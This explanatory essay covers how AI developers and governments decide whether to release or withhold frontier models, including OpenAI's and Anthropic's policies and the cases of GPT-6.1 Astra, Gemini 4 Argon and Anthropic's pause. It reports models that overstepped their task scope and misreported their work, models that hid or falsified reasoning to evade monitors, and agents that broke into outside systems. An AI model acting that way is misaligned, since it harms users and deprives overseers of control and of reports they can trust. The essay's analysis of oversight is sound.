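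There is still a good case for letting someone other than the developer stop a release, because the developer earns money if the model is released. An outside authority can also consider secret intelligence about possible attackers. The GPT-5.6 delay was short and left time for further testing, so it may have been justified even if the model turned out to be safe. Anthropic itself said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases if it acted under a law with a fair and transparent process "grounded in technical facts".

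A developer that cooperates with government before launch may still have to withdraw its model. Anthropic worked with the US government, among others, to test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch, but had to shut the model down three days after launch. A developer has reason to ask reviewers what result would satisfy them and to get the answer in writing. It should also tell business customers, particularly those abroad, that a government order could interrupt the service.

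These powers are much weaker once a developer has published a model's weights. The June directive worked because Anthropic could switch off its own servers. In July, the Chinese company Moonshot was preparing to publish the weights of Kimi K3. Once they were published, no American order could have removed copies from computers around the world. If governments restrict only the models they can switch off, some customers will move to models with published weights.

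## Who makes the decision, and when has the answer been no?

The company that made a model decides whether to sell it, unless a government steps in, as the US did with Fable 5. In practice, a few executives decide after other staff have tested the model and written up the risks. OpenAI and Anthropic have published rules for making this decision, but only for the worst dangers. OpenAI's apply to harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

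### OpenAI's procedure

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff run automated tests on every frontier model the company plans to release. They test a version that almost never refuses, to find out what a determined attacker could get out of the model. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of OpenAI leaders, which decides whether the model has crossed a threshold such as High or Critical. If the committee is unsure, it can ask for slower tests, such as red teaming by experts or laboratory trials.

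If a model has crossed a threshold, staff also write a report on its safeguards. The report covers the ways the model could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each, how well those safeguards work and how much risk remains. The committee can then recommend release, ask for more tests, or conclude that the safeguards are inadequate and propose changes.

The committee only makes recommendations, which OpenAI's leadership can reject, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) said this board committee can delay a release until the company has resolved any safety concerns. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, which makes it harder for leaders to overrule their advisers quietly.

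The framework also calls for staff to set an "efficacy threshold" for each safeguard, meaning how well it has to work. OpenAI's public case for GPT-6 Astra has no such threshold, and the framework doesn't commit the company to publishing one.

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. By August, it was revising the framework because Astra had come close to the Critical level. The 2025 version required OpenAI to halt development of a model at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had said in advance that it expected to update the framework before reaching that level, but it was rewriting the requirement just as it was about to apply.

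### Anthropic's procedure

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer together decide whether the Risk Report on the company's models is adequate and whether any release that depends on it can go ahead. Before they decide, staff experts draft the report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The two executives inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust afterwards. According to Fortune's October 2026 article *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, the trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock.

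Risk Reports come out every three to six months, so many releases fall between them. Anthropic must publish a separate analysis if a new model is significantly more capable than those it has already assessed. At least 200 employees see each report in full, and they are probably best placed to notice if one is misleading. They can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop staff raising safety concerns in public.

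Anthropic issued five versions of this policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Frequent changes may be sensible when models improve so quickly, but the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose them, and they are also the people the policy is meant to restrain. The board approves the changes after consulting the trust.

### Outside assessors

Both companies have recently let outsiders watch more closely. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works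 within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners who work inside large banks, but those examiners work for regulators that can order a bank to change its practices. METR can only publish what it finds. If a company delays publication until after a launch, customers will already be using the model when they learn about any problem METR found.

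Anthropic's policy automatically requires a full outside review of a Risk Report only when a model can automate AI research and the report's public version leaves out important information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review of all or part of any report, and that review may be private. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. They get 30 days and may finish after the executives have decided, but Anthropic says it will try to have the review completed before the board and the trust consider the report.

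These arrangements are still better than relying on a company's own account of its tests. An assessor inside the company can check whether staff ran the tests they reported and whether managers ignored bad results, which outsiders can't learn from a finished model.

### Commercial pressure

A company that delays a release loses money immediately, while other people would suffer most of the damage from releasing too early. Suppose, with invented figures, that launching a month sooner would earn the company $500 million but carry a 1% chance of an attack that does $100 billion of damage. If the company would have to pay $5 billion of that, its expected cost is $50 million, and launching early looks very profitable. The total expected damage is $1 billion, so launching early is worthwhile for society only if customers gain at least $500 million beyond what they pay.

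A company can launch a model sooner by spending less time testing it. *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (Financial Times, April 2025) reported that OpenAI's staff and outside testers had only days to evaluate its latest models. Testers had six months with GPT-4, and one said that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. That may be true, but automated tests find only what someone has thought to look for. Testing time was still short in 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute had only a few days with Fable 5's final safeguards.

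Companies can also launch a model before publishing its safety results. Fortune (2025) reported that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without the safety report known as a model card. Critics said this broke promises Google had made to the US government and at an international summit. Customers couldn't see the safety results when they started using the model, though a late report doesn't show that Google skipped the tests.

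Anthropic is now a listed company, so it also has outside shareholders to please, though its share structure protects it from some of the pressure. Fortune explained in October that the seven co-founders hold, through a company, a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on nearly everything except electing the trust's directors. Outside shareholders therefore can't vote to end a pause, but they can sell their shares. A falling price would hurt employees who own stock and make it more expensive to raise money for computing power.

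### When a rival releases first

Both companies' rules cover the case where a competitor releases a dangerous model without good safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its requirements, but it must first rigorously confirm what the competitor has done and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

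Anthropic made a broader change in February 2026. Its earlier policy committed it to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other companies did. The new policy lists both what Anthropic will do by itself and what it thinks the whole industry should do, but commits it only to the first. If its case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the board, the trust and the two executives must all approve the report. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the new reports let Anthropic signal that risk across the industry is unacceptably high, even if it decides to proceed.

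The argument for such clauses is that a careful company may achieve little by pausing alone. Anthropic argues that if it paused while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". This could well happen, but if the clauses let every company drop to just above the level of its least careful rival, that rival also effectively sets the standard for all of them. OpenAI's promise to announce any reduction is a useful check, because critics could then examine its claim about the competitor.

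Anthropic has also promised to delay development and release if it has a model that can automate AI research and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. The delay would last until Anthropic has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained or no longer believes it has a significant lead.

### The unilateralist's curse

Several careful companies can still produce a bad result, because only one of them has to release a dangerous model. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg (2016) analysed this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. They consider groups of well-meaning members, any of whom can take an action that affects everyone. Each member estimates separately whether the action would do more good than harm, and some estimates are wrong. The action happens if just one member favours it, and the most optimistic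 member is the most likely to have overestimated its value. Auctions have a similar problem, the winner's curse, because the highest bidder has often overvalued the prize.

Suppose five developers have similar models whose release would do more harm than good, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding to release. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one releases is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. With ten developers, it would be about 65%. To lower the risk for five developers to 10%, each would have to reduce its chance of error to about 2.1%.

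In reality, the mistakes would not be independent. Developers use similar tests and read the same research, so they may all be right or all be wrong. If they always made the same mistake, the chance of a release would stay at 10%. Rivalry makes releases more likely, because one company's release gives the others a reason to follow.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that members of such a group should sometimes defer to the others. If the five developers released a model only when at least three favoured it, the chance of a wrong release would fall below 1%. Giving every developer a veto would be safer still, but it would also block good releases. If each had a 10% chance of wrongly objecting to a beneficial model, the group would block it 41% of the time.

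A developer can apply this idea without a formal vote by asking why others with a similar model haven't released it. The answer may not be informative, because they might be waiting for cheaper processors. A formal agreement would help more, although competitors who agree to withhold products might face antitrust challenges. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has publicly praised a proposal by its chief scientist for industry-wide limits on AI development.

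### Imagen

In May 2022, a month after OpenAI opened its preview of DALL·E 2, Google described a competing image model called Imagen but released neither its code nor a public demonstration. Saharia, Chan, Saxena and colleagues (2022) explained the decision in *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding*. They worried that people would use the model for harassment and misinformation. Some of its training data also came from a web collection known to contain pornography and racist slurs, and early tests found that the model favoured lighter skin and Western gender stereotypes.

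Google then widened access in stages. It put a very limited version in a test app in late 2022 and began offering Imagen to selected business customers in 2023. In December 2023, about 19 months after the refusal, it made a successor, Imagen 2, generally available to approved cloud customers. By then, Google was checking training data, prompts and finished images for unsafe content. It also marked the images with SynthID, an invisible watermark that helps identify them as AI-generated.

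These measures dealt with several of the reasons Google had given in 2022 for withholding Imagen. By late 2023, Stable Diffusion was also freely available and OpenAI was selling DALL·E, so withholding Imagen prevented much less harm than it might have in early 2022 and lost Google more business. It is hard to tell how much the safeguards changed Google's decision and how much its rivals did.

The bias problem was also hard to fix before release. In February 2024, Google stopped its Gemini app from making pictures of people after it produced historically inaccurate ones, such as racially diverse German soldiers from the Second World War. Google had tuned the app to show a range of people but had not accounted for requests where that made no sense.

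### GPT-6.1 Astra

According to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026), OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it had dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model it had planned to launch in October. The model was meant to succeed GPT-6 Astra in ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, and to do harder work with less human help.

Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* that GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes gave users an inaccurate account of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was less lazy than its predecessor but not good enough at staying within the scope of its task and what users had authorised. For example, an assistant asked to tidy one folder might delete files in another and then report that it had touched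 only the first.

GPT-6 Astra behaved better than its predecessor in several tests, but OpenAI could not assume that each version would improve on the last, so a small change in the version number is a poor reason to skip testing.

The refusal is good evidence that OpenAI will cancel a planned launch, even with its developer conference approaching. It is weaker evidence that the company puts safety ahead of profit, because few businesses would want to pay for a model with these faults, which exceeded its instructions and misreported its work. A harder test would be a model that customers loved but was dangerous only to other people. OpenAI also lost only some of the expected sales, since GPT-6 Astra stayed on the market and a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out about seven weeks later.

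Outside experts mostly approved, with reservations. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the decision but said such choices should not depend solely on a company's voluntary process. Barez also warned that training a model to do better on the tests it failed may not fix the underlying fault. A better score for GPT-6.2 Astra could therefore mean either that the model is more honest or that it has learned what those tests measure.

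Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, thought it peculiar that people were debating the decision, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. Carmakers, though, have to meet legal standards for brakes that they did not write, and such standards are missing in this case. Baronchelli added that testing one AI agent at a time may not predict how a group of them will behave, and that the information OpenAI had released did not show how likely this model was to cause harm.

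### Gemini 4 Argon

Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Google said it would withhold its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for the time being. OpenAI's decision was about faults in one particular model, so it gave Google little reason to hold back. Google feared that hackers would misuse a model that was very good at finding software flaws. *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, in Hürriyet Daily News, quotes Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, as saying that releasing abilities at this level safely "requires a phased approach". At first, only vetted cybersecurity experts got the model. Google also volunteered to give the US government early access and said it would gather testers' feedback before making the model widely available.

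Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* for security organisations offers an example of the conditions placed on access. Google checks each applicant's background. Members may give access only to their own security teams, must track how employees use it, and may not share or resell it. They may analyse malicious software and simulate attacks they have permission to carry out, but only for defence or academic research.

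Google never presented this as a permanent refusal. *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon* (Schenck, 2026) said on the day of the announcement that access would expand to subscribers of Google's AI Ultra plan once the company was convinced the model was robust enough. On 13 October, *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers, which ended the restriction after 13 days.

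That gave security teams a short head start. If testers had found a serious fault, Google would have had very little time to fix and retest the safeguards, so the brief delay suggests either that they found nothing serious or that Google had already done most of the work. The gap for GPT-5.6 in the summer was also 13 days, so a short limited preview looks more like an ordinary stage of a launch than a refusal.

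### Staff doubts and Anthropic's pause

By late November, some people inside Anthropic and OpenAI doubted that their newest models should be released at all. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report of 24 November, drew on more than two dozen sources. They said both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them difficult, or even impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some of the most advanced models hid their reasoning or wrote a false version to satisfy the people monitoring them.

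Some sources thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Several feared that executives would choose profits over safety. OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us".

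The report doesn't show how common these views are. Two dozen people are a small part of the two companies' staff, and worried employees are more likely to talk to a journalist. But some of the two dozen had direct knowledge of models that outsiders can't examine. Their accounts also fit what OpenAI had published about GPT-6 Astra, which could evade some monitoring when testers told it to.

Six days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the company was pausing general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to work on security and alignment. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable ones. Amodei said no incident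 had prompted these steps.

Unlike Google's restriction, the pause has no end date and applies to models that Anthropic has not yet announced. Anthropic loses little business at first, because it had launched Claude Fable 5.2 only three weeks earlier. It will lose more if competitors release better models during the pause. Unless Anthropic publishes how much its filters have to improve, outsiders won't be able to tell whether it ended the pause because the filters were good enough or because it was losing customers.

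The training delay may achieve less than its length suggests. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. One company's delay has little effect when others continue development, although it may still give Anthropic time to protect its own systems.

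### Does withholding a model make people safer?

Companies often keep using models they withhold from customers. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers. Unreleased models have also caused some of the most serious incidents. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained access to an Australian Medicare portal, and in July others broke into Hugging Face. Refusing to sell those models would not have prevented either incident. Anthropic's spokesperson accepted the general point, telling Axios that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

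Withholding a model still protects against misuse by customers, because criminals can't send requests to a model they can't reach. It protects much less against a model that acts on its own. A company that refuses a release because the model goes beyond its instructions should therefore also restrict its own staff's use of the model. By late September, OpenAI had suspended the training that lets its most capable models use tools. Anthropic's policy requires it to analyse the risks of some models that it uses only internally, but the public will usually know less about these models than about a product.

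Secrecy also doesn't last. Just Security reported that at least one group had gained unauthorised access to Mythos through one of Anthropic's vendors, and that Chinese companies had repeatedly matched leading American models within months. It concluded that restricting Mythos might slow the spread of such abilities but would not prevent it. The benefit of withholding a model therefore depends heavily on whether defenders use the delay to fix their software.

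When a company withholds a model, honest users lose its benefits. The loss was small for GPT-6.1 Astra, because customers still had GPT-6 Astra and missed only the improvements. It would be much larger if a company permanently withheld a model that could find new drugs or repair old software that nobody maintains. Trusted access for specialists would recover part of that loss.

If the best models stay inside a few companies, those companies also gain power over everyone else. They can use the models to do research, write software and build still better models, while competitors and the public work with weaker ones. Some people think the solution is for companies to use their best models internally and sell the resulting products instead of access to the models. Customers would get some of the benefits, but the companies would choose which ones. Outside assessors and government testers can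 report on how a company uses its models, but they can't give others the same advantage.

Sceptics also suspect that companies exaggerate the danger of their models because "too dangerous to release" is good advertising. This suspicion is more reasonable for Google's Argon than for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra. Google's reason for restricting Argon was its skill at finding software flaws, which is also a reason for a business to want it, and the company announced the restriction along with strong test scores. OpenAI's reason for dropping Astra was that it was deceptive and exceeded its instructions, which would attract few customers. A claim of danger is also more believable when outsiders have tested the model, as the UK AI Security Institute has with several, or when the company loses a lot of money by acting on it.

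Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield thinks the companies' talk of restraint can be a distraction. In the comments collected by the Science Media Centre, Newman-Griffis said that the more AI companies talk about slowing down, "the less change we see", and called for enforceable rules led by governments. Barez was more hopeful and saw real momentum among the leading developers for an agreed slowdown, but wanted independent evaluators involved and did not want the companies to shape regulation for their own benefit.
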